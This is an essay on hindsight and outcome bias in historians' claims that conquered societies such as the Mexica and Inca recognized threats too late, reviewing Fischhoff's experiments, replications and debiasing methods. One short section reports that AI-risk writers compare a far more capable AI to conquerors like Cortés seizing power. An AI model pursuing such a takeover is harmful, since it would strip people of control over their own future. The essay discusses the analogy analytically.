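# Hindsight bias and the claim that displaced societies recognized threats too late

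## What it means to say a society saw the danger too late

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. It is relevant when histories of conquest and colonization judge, as they commonly do, that a society recognized a threat too late to prevent its displacement, meaning its loss of control over its land, government or future to newcomers. This judgment is sometimes right, but everyone who makes it knows an outcome that the people being judged did not know.

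In the popular story, the Mexica, who led the Aztec empire from Tenochtitlan, expected the god Quetzalcoatl to return from the east in a certain year. Hernán Cortés happened to land that year, 1519, and the ruler Moctezuma took him for the god. Moctezuma let a few hundred Spaniards into his capital, gave up his empire to them, and saw the danger only when it was too late to act.

The story that the Mexica god Quetzalcoatl had promised to return, and that Moctezuma took Cortés for him, is probably a later invention, as the historian Camilla Townsend argued in *Burying the White Gods* (2003). Moctezuma could still have seen the danger too late, since a ruler can also mistake an invader for an ambassador.

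### The parts of the charge

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, his account of why some peoples conquered others, Diamond (1997) wrote that the Aztec emperor "miscalculated even more grossly when he took Cortés for a returning god". The comparison is with Atahuallpa, the Inca emperor whom Francisco Pizarro captured at Cajamarca, in Peru, in 1532. To test such a claim, a reader has to know who failed to recognize the danger, what they failed to recognize, by what date they needed to recognize it, on what evidence, and what they could then have done.

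The claim that a society saw the danger too late depends on who had to see it and what they had to see. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Mexica, fought the Spaniards briefly and then became their most important allies. To them, a threat to Moctezuma could look like an opportunity. Seeing the danger could mean recognizing that the strangers were men, that they were hostile, that they meant to stay, or that more ships would follow. A ruler could get some of these right and others wrong. Atahuallpa certainly knew that his captors were hostile by the time he offered a ransom, but in Diamond's account he didn't realize that they were the advance party of a permanent conquest and would not leave once he had paid.

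Whether a society saw the danger too late depends on the latest useful date, the last moment when recognizing the danger could still have changed the outcome. That date may be earlier than the story assumes. Townsend holds that, given European ships, steel and horses, Cortés or some expedition soon after his was bound to conquer the Aztecs. If so, an extra month's warning in 1519 would have helped Moctezuma very little.

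Diamond acknowledges that nobody living in the New World had been to the Old, so nobody there could have had specific information about the Spaniards. He is still inclined to think that Atahuallpa "should" have been warier, and he attributes the lapse to the Incas' experience of only a few kinds of human behaviour. Diamond rightly puts "should" in quotation marks, because Atahuallpa could have met that standard only by reasoning from the experience of a society he did not live in.

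The phrase "too late" also covers three different claims about a ruler. One is that he did not notice the danger. This is the easiest to refute, because a single lookout's report would disprove it, but it is sometimes true. The Spanish began conquering Panama in 1510, about 600 miles from the Inca frontier, and the Incas seem not to have heard of them until Pizarro landed on the Peruvian coast in 1527.

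Another claim is that the ruler noticed the danger but misjudged it. To support this, a historian needs evidence of what he believed at the time. His orders and preparations are better evidence than speeches a chronicler wrote for him decades later.

A ruler may also have judged the danger correctly but been unable to win, which is not a failure of recognition. Evidence for this has to concern weapons, allies and the likely consequences of each alternative. In Townsend's reading, Moctezuma knew by the time the Spaniards neared his city that they won battles in the open field, and a long, bloody fight so close to home would have lost him the obedience of the surrounding peoples. If so, letting Cortés in may have been his least bad choice. Historians cannot tell from that decision alone whether he understood the danger, because he could have done the same if he had been deceived.

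### Four stages of recognition

"Recognition" needs the same treatment. There is a useful precedent in Diamond (2003), in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, a lecture about societies that ruined their own environments. A group, he suggested, may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it has arrived, fail even to try to solve it, or try and fail. A group that tries and fails has plainly recognized its problem, so that last failure falls outside recognition. For threats from newcomers, recognition has four separable stages:

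- noticing the newcomers, when someone learns that strangers have come;
- identifying the danger, when someone works out what harm they could do;
- believing it serious, when the people with power think that harm probable and large enough to deserve a costly answer;
- deciding to respond, when those people choose an action.

A society can pass one stage and fail at the next. The Norse settlers of Iceland, one of Diamond's cases, saw the soil but failed at the second stage because they assumed it was like the soil at home. They cleared the forests for pasture, as they would have done on the heavy clays of Norway, but Icelandic soil is light volcanic ash, and half of it blew or washed into the sea within a few generations. Mining companies in Montana got much further through the stages. They knew that their waste was toxic and dumped it anyway, because other people would bear the consequences.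 A governor who profits from trade with newcomers could likewise fully understand the danger and do nothing.

Different people also reach the stages at different times. A lookout on the coast may identify a danger years before a council in the capital believes in it, so a claim that "the society" recognized something on a given date is incomplete unless it specifies who reached which stage.

### Four errors in the judge

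Hindsight bias distorts people's sense of how likely an event was, as the ambush at Cajamarca shows. Diamond calls Pizarro's trap obvious, though he grants that it looks so in hindsight. Atahuallpa had an army of about 80,000 and Pizarro had 168 men. Atahuallpa's main source was an envoy who had spent two days with the Spaniards and seen them at their most disorganized. The envoy reported that they were not fighting men and that he could tie them all up if he had 200 Indians. The Spaniards were astonished at how well the ambush worked. If they did not expect that result, Atahuallpa can hardly have found the trap obvious.

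Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision maker knew. It can occur even when the person judging knows the exact probabilities. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students a description of a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the man lives and in the other he dies, with everything else the same. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. They knew the odds in both versions, so misjudging them could not explain the difference.

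Historians do this to whole political movements. Herbert Butterfield complained in 1931 of colleagues who "praise revolutions provided they have been successful".

Results are sometimes relevant to judging a decision. Baron and Hershey allow that a judge who does not know what the decision maker knew may fairly treat a bad result as a hint of a bad decision. This is why governments hold inquiries into disasters and seldom into successes. The exception matters for conquered peoples because conquerors often burned their records, which can leave later judges unable to tell what they knew.

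The historian's fallacy is the assumption that past decision makers had the information and viewpoint of those who study them later. Fischer (1970) named it in *Historians' Fallacies*, after the "psychologist's fallacy" that William James had described. He illustrates it with a comic example, a letter from France dated May 24, 1337, announcing that the Hundred Years' War had begun that day, and with the serious case of Pearl Harbor. Northridge observed in *Pearl Harbor*, an article from the CIA's files, that the name had become a symbol of American failure to read "the many omens" of war. Fischer answers such complaints with the work of Roberta Wohlstetter, who found that signals of the attack had always come mixed with contradictory signals and useless information. In hindsight, people remember only the warnings that fitted what happened.

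Historians can commit this fallacy when they praise people as well as when they condemn them. Fischer criticizes one historian for calling the American Federalists stupid because they misread their society, and another for coming close to crediting John Adams with knowing that he was a Founding Father. He also thinks Douglas Southall Freeman, the biographer of Robert E. Lee, overcorrected by telling readers only what Lee knew at each moment. Fischer finds this artificial because every reader knows who won the Civil War and because hindsight has real advantages. A historian can use later knowledge to explain what happened and still leave it out when judging what Lee should have done.

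Some writers trace the idea to the critic Matthew Arnold. In his *Introduction* to an 1880 anthology of English poetry, he warned that readers who treat a poem as a stage in a nation's development come to overrate it as poetry. He is a loose precursor at best, because he was worried about inflated praise (he disliked hearing Cædmon compared to Milton) and did not discuss what people in the past knew when they made decisions.

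Arnold's warning is arguably closer to presentism, which Fischer defines as interpreting an earlier thing in terms of what came after it. One of his examples is a textbook that treated Copernicus as if his role were to prepare the way for Isaac Newton. A more consequential example comes from the conquest of Mexico. Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica, had no word for "Indian" in 1519, and Townsend notes that its speakers had to describe Cortés's interpreter as "one of us people here". Asking why the Indians did not unite against the Europeans therefore attributes to both sides categories that the conquest itself brought into use. Someone could know exactly which reports reached Moctezuma, and so avoid the historian's fallacy, but still make this mistake.

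### Alarms and odds

A judge who has avoided all four errors still has to decide how much a warning was worth at the time. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that does not come, and a miss is a harm that comes without a warning. In an invented example, a kitchen smoke detector is in use for 10,000 evenings of cooking, ten of which have real fires. It goes off for nine of the fires and misses one. It also goes off on 5 percent of the other evenings because of toast or steam, which adds about 500 false alarms.

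The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a stated group of comparable cases, called the reference class. Here the reference class is evenings of cooking, and 0.1 percent of them involve a fire. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a sign is if the danger is real than if it is not. The alarm has a 90 percent chance of sounding if there is a fire and a 5 percent chance if there is not, so its likelihood ratio is 18. Multiplying the odds of fire before the alarm (1 to 999) by 18 gives odds of about 1 to 55. Even with this fairly good detector, there is a fire less than 2 percent of the time when the alarm sounds.

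A two percent chance of fire easily justifies checking the stove, but not hosing down the kitchen. The alarm threshold is the probability of harm above which a given response is worthwhile, and it is higher for responses that take more effort or do more damage. If the house does burn down one night, and an investigator learns that the detector sounded and the family was slow to get up, the family will look reckless unless the investigator also learns about the other 500 evenings.

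The same arithmetic applies to treating defeat as evidence of poor judgment. If Moctezuma would have lost even if he had been well informed, then defeat was about as probable with good judgment as with bad. The likelihood ratio would then be close to one, and the fall of Tenochtitlan would be almost no evidence about what he understood.

### Conquest as a precedent for AI

People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence now cite conquests as precedents. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares a future AI far more capable than humans to the British in Australia, who seized land and treated Aboriginal values and institutions as negligible. It also cites Cortés, who defeated an empire that far outnumbered his forces through timing and alliances with its discontented subjects. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has also drawn on the conquests.

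The comparison's argument about power does not depend on what Moctezuma understood, but its further moral, that the losers would have been safe if they had recognized the danger sooner, does. If he read the Spaniards correctly and lost anyway, a society in his position needs a workable response prepared in advance at least as much as it needs better ways to detect threats.

A fair test of the charge takes four steps, in this order:

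1. Correct the judge: estimate how far knowledge of the outcome has inflated the sense that it was foreseeable, and allow for that.
2. Date the knowledge: establish who had reached which stage of recognition by when, giving more weight to contemporary sources, which their makers produced before the outcome was known, than to retrospective sources, which date from after it.
3. Count the alarms: set the warnings that came true beside those that came to nothing, and the societies that fell beside those that survived.
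4. Set the standard: work out what people with that knowledge and those means could have done before the latest useful date, and hold them to that.

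## How much knowing the outcome distorts judgment, and how to correct for it

Correcting for hindsight requires an estimate of how much knowing the outcome has changed a person's judgment. Psychologists have measured this since 1975, when Baruch Fischhoff gave students short accounts of past events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it about twice as likely as the others did. Most later researchers have found the same tendency, but its size varies widely, and part of it may be legitimate learning.

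### The Gurkha war

One of the accounts, a passage of about 150 words from a history by E. L. Woodward, described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they fought bravely in mountains that suited their raiding tactics. The older British commanders knew only how to fight on the plains, their troops suffered from heat and cold, and all but one of the generals met minor defeats.

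Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, randomly divided readers into five groups. The Before group read a passage and a list of four possible endings. Each of the four After groups read the same passage with an added sentence that presented one of those endings as true. The real ending was a British victory, so three of the After groups read a false one. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been in light of the passage, with the four estimates adding up to 100 percent. Fischhoff wanted events familiar enough for students to reason about, but obscure enough that nobody would know the real ending and notice the deception.

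The table gives the average answers of 100 English-speaking students in Jerusalem, 20 to a group.

| Ending | Probability given by students who read no ending | Probability given by students who read this ending | Factor by which the odds rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% | 2.6 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% | 2.3 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% | 1.9 |
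| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% | 2.6 |

The last column is a ratio of odds. A 33.8 percent chance of a British victory means odds of 0.51 to 1 (33.8 to 66.2), and a 57.2 percent chance means odds of 1.34 to 1 (57.2 to 42.8). Dividing 1.34 by 0.51 gives about 2.6, the likelihood ratio that the students in effect attached to the news of a British victory. If the news had not affected their view of how likely that victory had looked beforehand, the ratio would have been 1.

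Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment: two on the Gurkha war, two on a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and one on each of two psychotherapy patients. In all 24 comparisons, the After group, which had read an ending, gave that ending a higher probability than the Before group did. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the likelihood ratio averaged 1.96, ranging from 1.2 to 3.5. The 23.4-point rise for a British victory was the largest of the 24, so the Gurkha example overstates the usual effect.

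The less probable an ending had seemed to the Before group, the more reading that it had happened raised students' estimates of its probability. Hindsight is therefore especially likely to distort judgments of the Mexica, since the fall of an empire to a few hundred strangers and their allies is a surprising ending. Still, only 2.1 percent of the students who had read an ending treated it as inevitable by giving it a probability of 100 percent.

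Even the Before group, unlike an observer in 1814, based its estimate of 33.8 percent on facts that a historian had selected in hindsight. Woodward knew who had won when he chose them for his paragraph, and he introduced the war as part of the "consolidation of British power".

### Which facts seem to matter

The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each of the passage's twelve statements was to the outcome. Among the Hebrew-speaking students, those who had read of a British victory gave 5.78 to the statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, compared with 4.28 from those who had read no ending and 4.11 from those who had read of a Gurkha victory. Students who had read no ending rated the statement that the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men the most relevant of all, at 6.00, but those who had read of a British victory gave it only 4.44.

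Knowing the outcome changes which evidence people think mattered, as well as how probable they think the event was. This is how the signals before Pearl Harbor became clear to later readers, and how a historian of Mexico can pick out the two or three reports that pointed to conquest and wonder how anyone missed them.

In 1974 Carl Bowles, a murderer serving a life sentence in Oregon, escaped while on an overnight pass. *Hindsight* (Fischhoff, 1974) uses the case to show that knowing an outcome changes how people interpret a record. Bowles had been a model prisoner, and if he had come back, his good behaviour would have confirmed that the warden was right to trust him. After he fled, a local newspaper wrote that his record "as we read it now" showed that he could not be trusted. Fischhoff thought the warden could learn little from this except "don't issue passes to prisoners you can see are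 going to escape". Telling societies to recognize their conquerors sooner can be just as unhelpful, unless someone can say which sign they should have acted on and how often the same sign appeared when there was no threat.

Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people fit a reported outcome into everything else they know about an event so quickly that they don't notice. They may also reason backwards from the outcome to its causes. He compared this with solving a maze from the exit, which makes it hard to see where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost.

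### Trying to set the ending aside

Fischhoff tested whether people can set aside their knowledge of an outcome, as a careful historian might try to do. He gave 80 students at the University of the Negev the passages with their endings and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. In 13 of 16 comparisons, they still gave the reported ending a higher probability than the original Before groups had. The average excess was 9.2 points, only slightly less than the 10.8 points among students who had not tried to ignore the ending.

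Two of the three exceptions in this experiment came from the Gurkha war. Students who tried to ignore a British victory put its probability at 29.8 percent, almost the same as the 29.4 percent from students who had never read of one. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error. He may be right, since the other three events showed large effects, but the same Gurkha passage had produced his most striking result in the previous experiment.

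His third experiment is the closest to what a historian does when judging Moctezuma. Another 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Guessers who had read that the British won thought the others had given a British victory a 39.4 percent chance, compared with 26.4 percent among guessers who did not know the ending. Over all four events, people who knew an ending credited those who did not with too much foresight in 14 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

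Knowing the outcome can also alter people's memory of what they themselves expected. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months later, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not. A conquistador or Mexica noble who described decades later what everyone had expected in 1519 had much more time for his memory to change in this way.

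### How well the findings have held up

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replication studies, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work, of which one succeeded and two failed.

In the successful attempt, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) closely repeated the experiment in which students tried to answer as if they did not know the ending. Among 890 participants, the average effect, *d*, was 0.60, where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the usual spread among individuals. At that size, the average person who knows the ending gives it a higher probability than about 73 percent of the people who do not. The same team also repeated an experiment in which people judged future results after learning an earlier one. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records an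 effect of 0.40 among 608 people in that replication.

In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people in Brazil, in a preregistered study. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. Across all their comparisons, the pooled effect was small but in the expected direction, at 0.12. The range of uncertainty printed beside it, 0.07 to 0.37, is so far from centred on 0.12 that one of the numbers is probably a misprint. This study and the other failed replication, by Pinto in 2024, may describe a single project, because both also looked at depressive symptoms and both report their main result in nearly the same words.

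Replications of one experiment are a small part of the evidence. The overview *Hindsight Bias*, by Blank, Musch and Pohl, cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham in 1991 found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. Guilbault and colleagues in 2004 found an average *d* of 0.39 across 95 studies. The best single estimate is therefore a modest effect, smaller than the one Chen and colleagues found and larger than the one in Brazil.

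The Brazilian study may have been too small to detect a modest effect. If its 431 people were spread evenly over five groups, as in the original design, each comparison had about 86 people per group. A comparison of that size would detect an effect of 0.60 about 97 times in 100, but an effect of 0.39 only about 72 times in 100. The result is therefore strong evidence against a large effect in that setting, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

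Fischhoff's groups were much smaller, mostly 13 to 20 people. With 20 people in each group, an effect of 0.60 would reach statistical significance only about half the time, yet he reported significant differences in 22 of his first 24 comparisons. His students may have shown a larger effect because he had not asked them to ignore the ending in that experiment, and chance may also have raised the number of significant results.

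Researchers now distinguish several forms of hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs's 2012 review, *Hindsight Bias*, describes three: misremembering one's own forecast ("I said it would happen"), believing that the event was inevitable, and believing that one could have foreseen it. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their expectations shifted towards the outcome, but they rated it as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew it. The claim that displaced societies recognized threats too late is mainly about foreseeability, so evidence about memory alone cannot show that historians exaggerate how foreseeable the threats were.

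### When the outcome is evidence

Fischhoff raised the main objection to his own findings, that people can properly learn something from an outcome. He imagined a judge who knows of four wars exactly like the Gurkha war, two of which the Gurkhas won, and who therefore gives them a 50 percent chance. If the Gurkhas win a fifth, the judge can raise the estimate to 60 percent without error, simply by counting three wins in five. That 10-point rise is almost exactly the average rise in Fischhoff's first experiment.

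The philosopher Brian Hedden (2019) argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that hindsight bias is generally permissible and sometimes required. One of his examples is a juror who must decide how probable a derailment was on a dangerous stretch of railway, given the evidence available beforehand. She cannot be certain that she has weighed that evidence correctly. If a train did derail, she is more likely to have underrated the danger than overrated it, so she should raise her estimate of how probable the evidence made a derailment. A blog post, *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, similarly argues that people who trust their own judgment but are unsure what they used to think should conclude from an event that they had probably half expected it.

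How much should the juror's estimate rise? Suppose that her guesses about the correct probability average *m*, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of *s*. If the event happens, Bayes' rule moves her average to

*m* + *s*²/*m*.

In Fischhoff's experiments the average of *m* was 25 percent, because the probabilities of the four possible endings had to add up to 100 percent. A rise of 10.8 points from there is rational if *s* is about 16 points, and a student who has read 150 words about an unfamiliar war could reasonably be that unsure. The rise from 33.8 to 57.2 percent is harder to defend, because it requires an *s* of about 28 points. A student would have to find both a 6 percent chance and a 62 percent chance of a British victory quite plausible.

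On these figures, Fischhoff's first experiment does not prove that his students were irrational. Nor does their acceptance of the false endings, since they had no reason to doubt them. But the false endings do show how little the passage itself constrained its readers. The four After groups gave their own endings probabilities that add up to about 171 percent, and each group presumably thought it was reading the same evidence correctly.

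When we judge whether people recognized a threat too late, though, it matters more whether they could have known something than whether we know it now. Roese and Vohs describe a lawsuit in which a physician missed a tumour on an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has seen a later X-ray with an unmistakable growth, testifies that the first should have spotted it. The later X-ray is excellent evidence for treating the patient now, but it didn't exist when the first physician made the diagnosis.

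Historians can apply the same separation to their own reasoning by listing what the outcome taught them and checking whether anyone knew each item at the time. On Townsend's reading, Moctezuma knew that the Spaniards won battles in the open field, so historians may hold that knowledge against him from the date he learned it. He could not know in 1519 which of his subjects would still be fighting beside Cortés in 1521. Historians may use the fact that this alliance lasted to explain the conquest, but not to judge a decision Moctezuma made before the alliance had proved durable.

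Hedden's argument still partly applies after this sorting, because the outcome may be evidence that the reports of the time were more alarming than the surviving ones suggest. This inference is fair but weak if a well-informed ruler would have lost anyway.

### From students to historians

Fischhoff's participants were students who spent 20 to 30 minutes on a questionnaire, whereas historians spend years on a subject. But in his essay *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff argued that people who study the past professionally show the same biases as everyone else. Expertise in general does not seem to remove the bias. Roese and Vohs cite studies of physicians, auditors, managers and legal judgments. In the legal research, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) examined whether reasonable precautions look inadequate after an accident.

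A historian's knowledge could either reduce hindsight bias or increase it. Someone who has read the archives is less unsure about what the evidence supported, so by the formula above her judgment should shift less when she learns the outcome. But she also has far more material for building an explanation. Fischhoff compares an explanation that fits every known fact to a suit tailored so closely to one man in one pose that it won't fit him when he breathes out. With enough possible causes to choose from, a good historian can explain any outcome, including ones that never happened.

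Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is stronger when people have a better story to explain the outcome, and that a surprising outcome increases the bias only if people find an explanation that resolves their surprise. The conquest of Mexico meets both conditions unusually well, because the outcome was astonishing and the tale of the returning god offered a simple explanation. That tale may have lasted partly because it made the defeat feel predictable, though no experiment has shown this.

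Some direct evidence on people who write or judge history comes from a 2018 study by Aileen Oeberst and colleagues, which compared versions of Wikipedia articles from before and after a wide range of events. Most of the articles showed no hindsight bias, but articles about disasters did, and readers of those articles then found the disasters more foreseeable. Accounts of conquest may show the same bias, since a conquest is a disaster for the people who lost.

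In 2001, Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow reported experiments in which experts judged whether well-known episodes, such as the Cuban missile crisis, could have ended differently. Experts who liked explaining events by general laws were more inclined to dismiss the alternatives. This suggests that how inevitable a historian finds a conquest may depend more on her theory of conquest than on how much she has read about the event.

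### A rough discount

These measurements allow a crude correction. Suppose a historian, knowing how things ended, thinks a sensible observer in 1519 would have put the chance of a Spanish conquest at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. Dividing those odds by Fischhoff's average ratio of 1.96 gives about 2 to 1, or 67 percent. The corrected estimate would be 77 percent with the smallest of his ratios and 53 percent with the largest.

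The discount should be smaller if some of the shift is legitimate learning, or if the Brazilian result is closer to the truth than Fischhoff's. It should be larger for an outcome that few people would have predicted. Whatever its size, the discount matters most for probabilities in the middle of the range. An even chance becomes 66 percent in hindsight, which is enough to make a gamble look like a mistake. A historian whose hindsight estimate is 95 percent should lower it only to 91. Hindsight bias of the measured size could not by itself make a negligible danger seem overwhelming, so pointing out that the bias exists is not enough to refute someone who thinks a warning was clear at the time.

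Testing a claim about lateness also requires probability estimates for several dates rather than a single one. *Hindsight bias redefined* describes four experiments in which people watched videos or read short stories and judged how likely an outcome looked at specific points as events unfolded, both in foresight and in hindsight. The researchers then plotted likelihood against time and compared the two curves. A historian of Mexico could do something similar by estimating the danger month by month, using only the reports that had arrived by then. The gap that matters is the one between the foresight and hindsight estimates at the last date when recognizing the threat could still have helped. Hindsight may distort the dates as well as the estimated likelihood, since Fischhoff notes that people who look back also exaggerate how fast "inevitable" changes happened.

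Correcting the probability does not correct outcome bias, which may be the larger problem. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* repeated Baron and Hershey's first experiment on medical decisions and found effects of 0.77 in the comparison for patients and 1.1 in the comparison for physicians, up from 0.21 and 0.53 in the original. Even participants who agreed that they should not consider the outcome rated decisions more harshly when the outcome was bad.

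### Remedies, from the weakest up

Warning people about hindsight bias does almost nothing to reduce it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the 1975 paper, concludes that warnings have "no discernible effect". In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler explained the bias to all 90 participants before they began. The participants still showed it, and had little idea which of their answers it had affected. A historian's promise in a preface to beware of hindsight is therefore no evidence that the book avoids it.

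Arguing for other outcomes works better. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, Fischhoff recommends that people try to convince themselves the event could have turned out otherwise, perhaps by attacking their reasons for thinking it inevitable. Roese and Vohs likewise conclude that considering other causal explanations can reduce the bias. A historian of the conquest of Mexico could write the most persuasive account possible of Cortés failing, using only facts from before he succeeded.

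This remedy can overcorrect. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of methods for reducing bias, offers two reasons why thinking about the opposite might help. People may split the difference between the two possibilities, or they may become less certain. In both cases their estimates move towards the midpoint, whether or not the truth lies there. If the evidence at the time supported a 90 percent chance of danger, an exercise that lowers a historian's estimate to 60 percent makes her less accurate.

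Imagining many alternatives adds another distortion. Tetlock and Lebow found that when experts broke the alternatives to an actual outcome down into specific scenarios, they gave those alternatives more probability in total, so that the probabilities of all the possibilities added up to more than 100 percent. Suppose a historian gives the conquest 70 percent and everything else 30. She then lists six ways in which Cortés might have failed, from a shipwreck to a Tlaxcalan victory, and judges each on its own to be worth 10 percent, which brings her total to 130. Scaling everything back to 100 would leave the conquest at 54 percent, but much of that drop comes from the length of her list. The experts most open to alternatives were the most prone to this inflation, so a historian who avoids hindsight bias can end up overestimating the alternatives instead. A partial safeguard is to fix the list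 before estimating anything, and to make the figures add up to 100, as Fischhoff did with his students.

Salmen and colleagues tried the simpler method of removing the outcome from the page. They first showed students at Heidelberg University a scenario with its outcome, and the students gave that outcome an average probability of 58.9 percent while trying to ignore it. When the same students then saw the scenario without the outcome, their average fell to 49.2 percent, almost identical to the 49.8 percent given by people who had never seen the outcome. The students still remembered the outcome a minute later. The researchers think that people take a prominently displayed outcome as a hint to use it, and that removing the outcome removes the hint.

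It is the largest correction in any of these studies, but the students may also have lowered their figures because being asked twice made them think they should change their answer. The 64 who returned two weeks later tended to stay near their last answer. People whose last answer had followed the outcome now gave it 63.2 percent, against 54.2 percent for those whose last answer had not. The order of work could matter in the same way for a historian, who might write down an estimate from a file of dated reports, with the ending removed, before drafting the chapter that explains why the ending came about.

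When argument is not enough, Fischhoff recommends returning to the original records. He asks whether there are transcripts of what reached the command at Pearl Harbor before 7 a.m. on December 7, or diaries that show how Chamberlain saw Hitler in 1939. The effect of this remedy is the least well measured of all. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* suggests only that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives "might help". But a dated report can prove that somebody knew a particular thing on a particular day, whereas arguing with oneself can change an estimate without showing whether the new one is better. A memoir is much weaker proof. In the Heidelberg study, the people who said they remembered their earlier answers exactly gave the later answers that leaned furthest towards the outcome.

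## Establishing what contemporaries knew, and when

People's memories of what they expected drift towards what happened. To learn what a court or council understood at the time, a historian therefore has to find out when each piece of evidence was written and who the writer's informants were. The basic tool is a list of sources. Each entry gives the date of the events, the date of writing, the writer, the chain of informants, anyone who stood to gain from the account, and what the source cannot show.

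### Making the list

Catalogues and textbooks usually date an account by the events it describes, which can hide how much later it was written. An anthology may print a speech under 1642 although the only account of it dates from 1660. The list should give both dates, and the date of the oldest surviving copy if the original is lost.

Whether a source is contemporary or retrospective depends on the outcome in question. A diary from the second year of a ten-year war is retrospective about how the war began, but contemporary evidence of how foreseeable its end was. The Florentine Codex's Nahuatl account of the conquest of Mexico was written decades later, so it is retrospective on almost any question about 1519.

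A writer's interests affect how much weight an account deserves. A conqueror who wants a pension has reason to exaggerate the enemy's strength, and a defeated noble family has reason to blame a dead ruler. These motives don't make an account false, but if a writer would have made the same statement whether or not it was true, its likelihood ratio is one and it provides no evidence. Details that did not help the writer's case deserve more weight.

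Agreement between accounts adds evidence only if their writers learned of the events independently. Suppose chroniclers are three times as likely to report that a king feared invasion when he did as when he did not. Two independent reports then multiply the odds that he feared it by nine. If one chronicler copied the other, the two reports multiply the odds only by three, however many later books repeat them.

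Expensive actions are better evidence of belief than other recorded actions. A ruler who paid for new forts must have taken some danger seriously, but he may have had another enemy in mind, so the historian also needs the orders that explain what the forts were for. Inaction is harder to interpret, because the ruler may have been unaware of the threat, unconvinced of it or unable to respond.

The last entry is for what no source can show, and its interpretation depends heavily on how well records survived. Suppose a court that knew of a danger had a 90 percent chance of leaving a record that still exists. If historians search and find nothing, the odds that the court knew fall to a tenth of what they were. If conquerors burned the archive and the chance was only 2 percent, finding nothing lowers the odds by just 2 percent, which is almost no evidence that the court was unaware of the danger.

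### Freeman's rule

Douglas Southall Freeman applied a strict form of this discipline throughout his four-volume life of Robert E. Lee, published in 1934 and 1935, by telling readers only what the Confederate general knew at each moment. He thought military history could fail to instruct because it was "too informative", according to EBSCO's *R. E. Lee by Douglas Southall Freeman*. Before the battle of Chancellorsville in 1863, the Union general Joseph Hooker marched around Lee's flank. An admirer of the book recalls in the Academy of Achievement's *R.E. Lee, A Biography* that readers learn what Hooker is doing only when Lee does.

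Under the rule, a biographer must check whether each fact had reached Lee yet. But the rule covers only one man's knowledge, and Lamplugh (2019), in *Polishing the "Marble Man"*, notes that it leaves out many of the exploits of Lee's own army. A historian of a whole society would need to repeat the check for lookouts, merchants, provincial governors and allies, who each knew different things.

The rule also leaves out what a person could have learned. A general who never sent out scouts would look blameless in a biography confined to what he knew, even if his ignorance was his own fault. One remedy is to add a list of what he could have discovered with ordinary effort, for example by reading a report on his desk or questioning a returning envoy.

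Limiting the information does not make a biographer impartial either. Freeman saluted Lee's statue in Richmond every day, according to American Heritage's *Getting Right with Robert E. Lee*, and wrote that Lee needed no interpretation because he was "his own clear interpreter". A biographer who admires his subject that much may accept the subject's own account of what he knew.

### A letter of 1837 and a speech of about 1642

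On August 18, 1837, the Hawaiian scholar and royal adviser David Malo wrote to Kīna‘u, the kingdom's premier, and to the chief Mataio Kekūanā‘o‘a. He told them that when a big wave comes in, large fish arrive from the dark ocean and devour the small fish of the shallows. He warned that the white men's ships had brought people from powerful countries who knew that the Hawaiians were few, and that "they will eat us up". Punahou Bulletin's *David (Davida) Malo* quotes the passage in English from a book by the historian Noelani Arista and cites the original in the Archives of Hawai‘i.

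The date makes this letter unusually strong evidence. Malo wrote it more than 55 years before the Hawaiian monarchy fell in January 1893, so he cannot have shaped his warning to fit the overthrow. The letter shows that a well-placed Hawaiian had identified the danger, thought it was serious and told people in power.

The passage does not prove that he foresaw the events of 1893. He named no country, date or method, and he may have been thinking of something much nearer. The British naval captain Edward Belcher had arrived on July 8. According to the Hawaiian government's own record, in the University of Hawai‘i at Mānoa's *Account of Captain Belcher's Proceedings*, Belcher consulted resident foreigners first and met Kīna‘u only after two days. That record is also contemporary, dating from October 1837, but its writers were defending their side of a quarrel.

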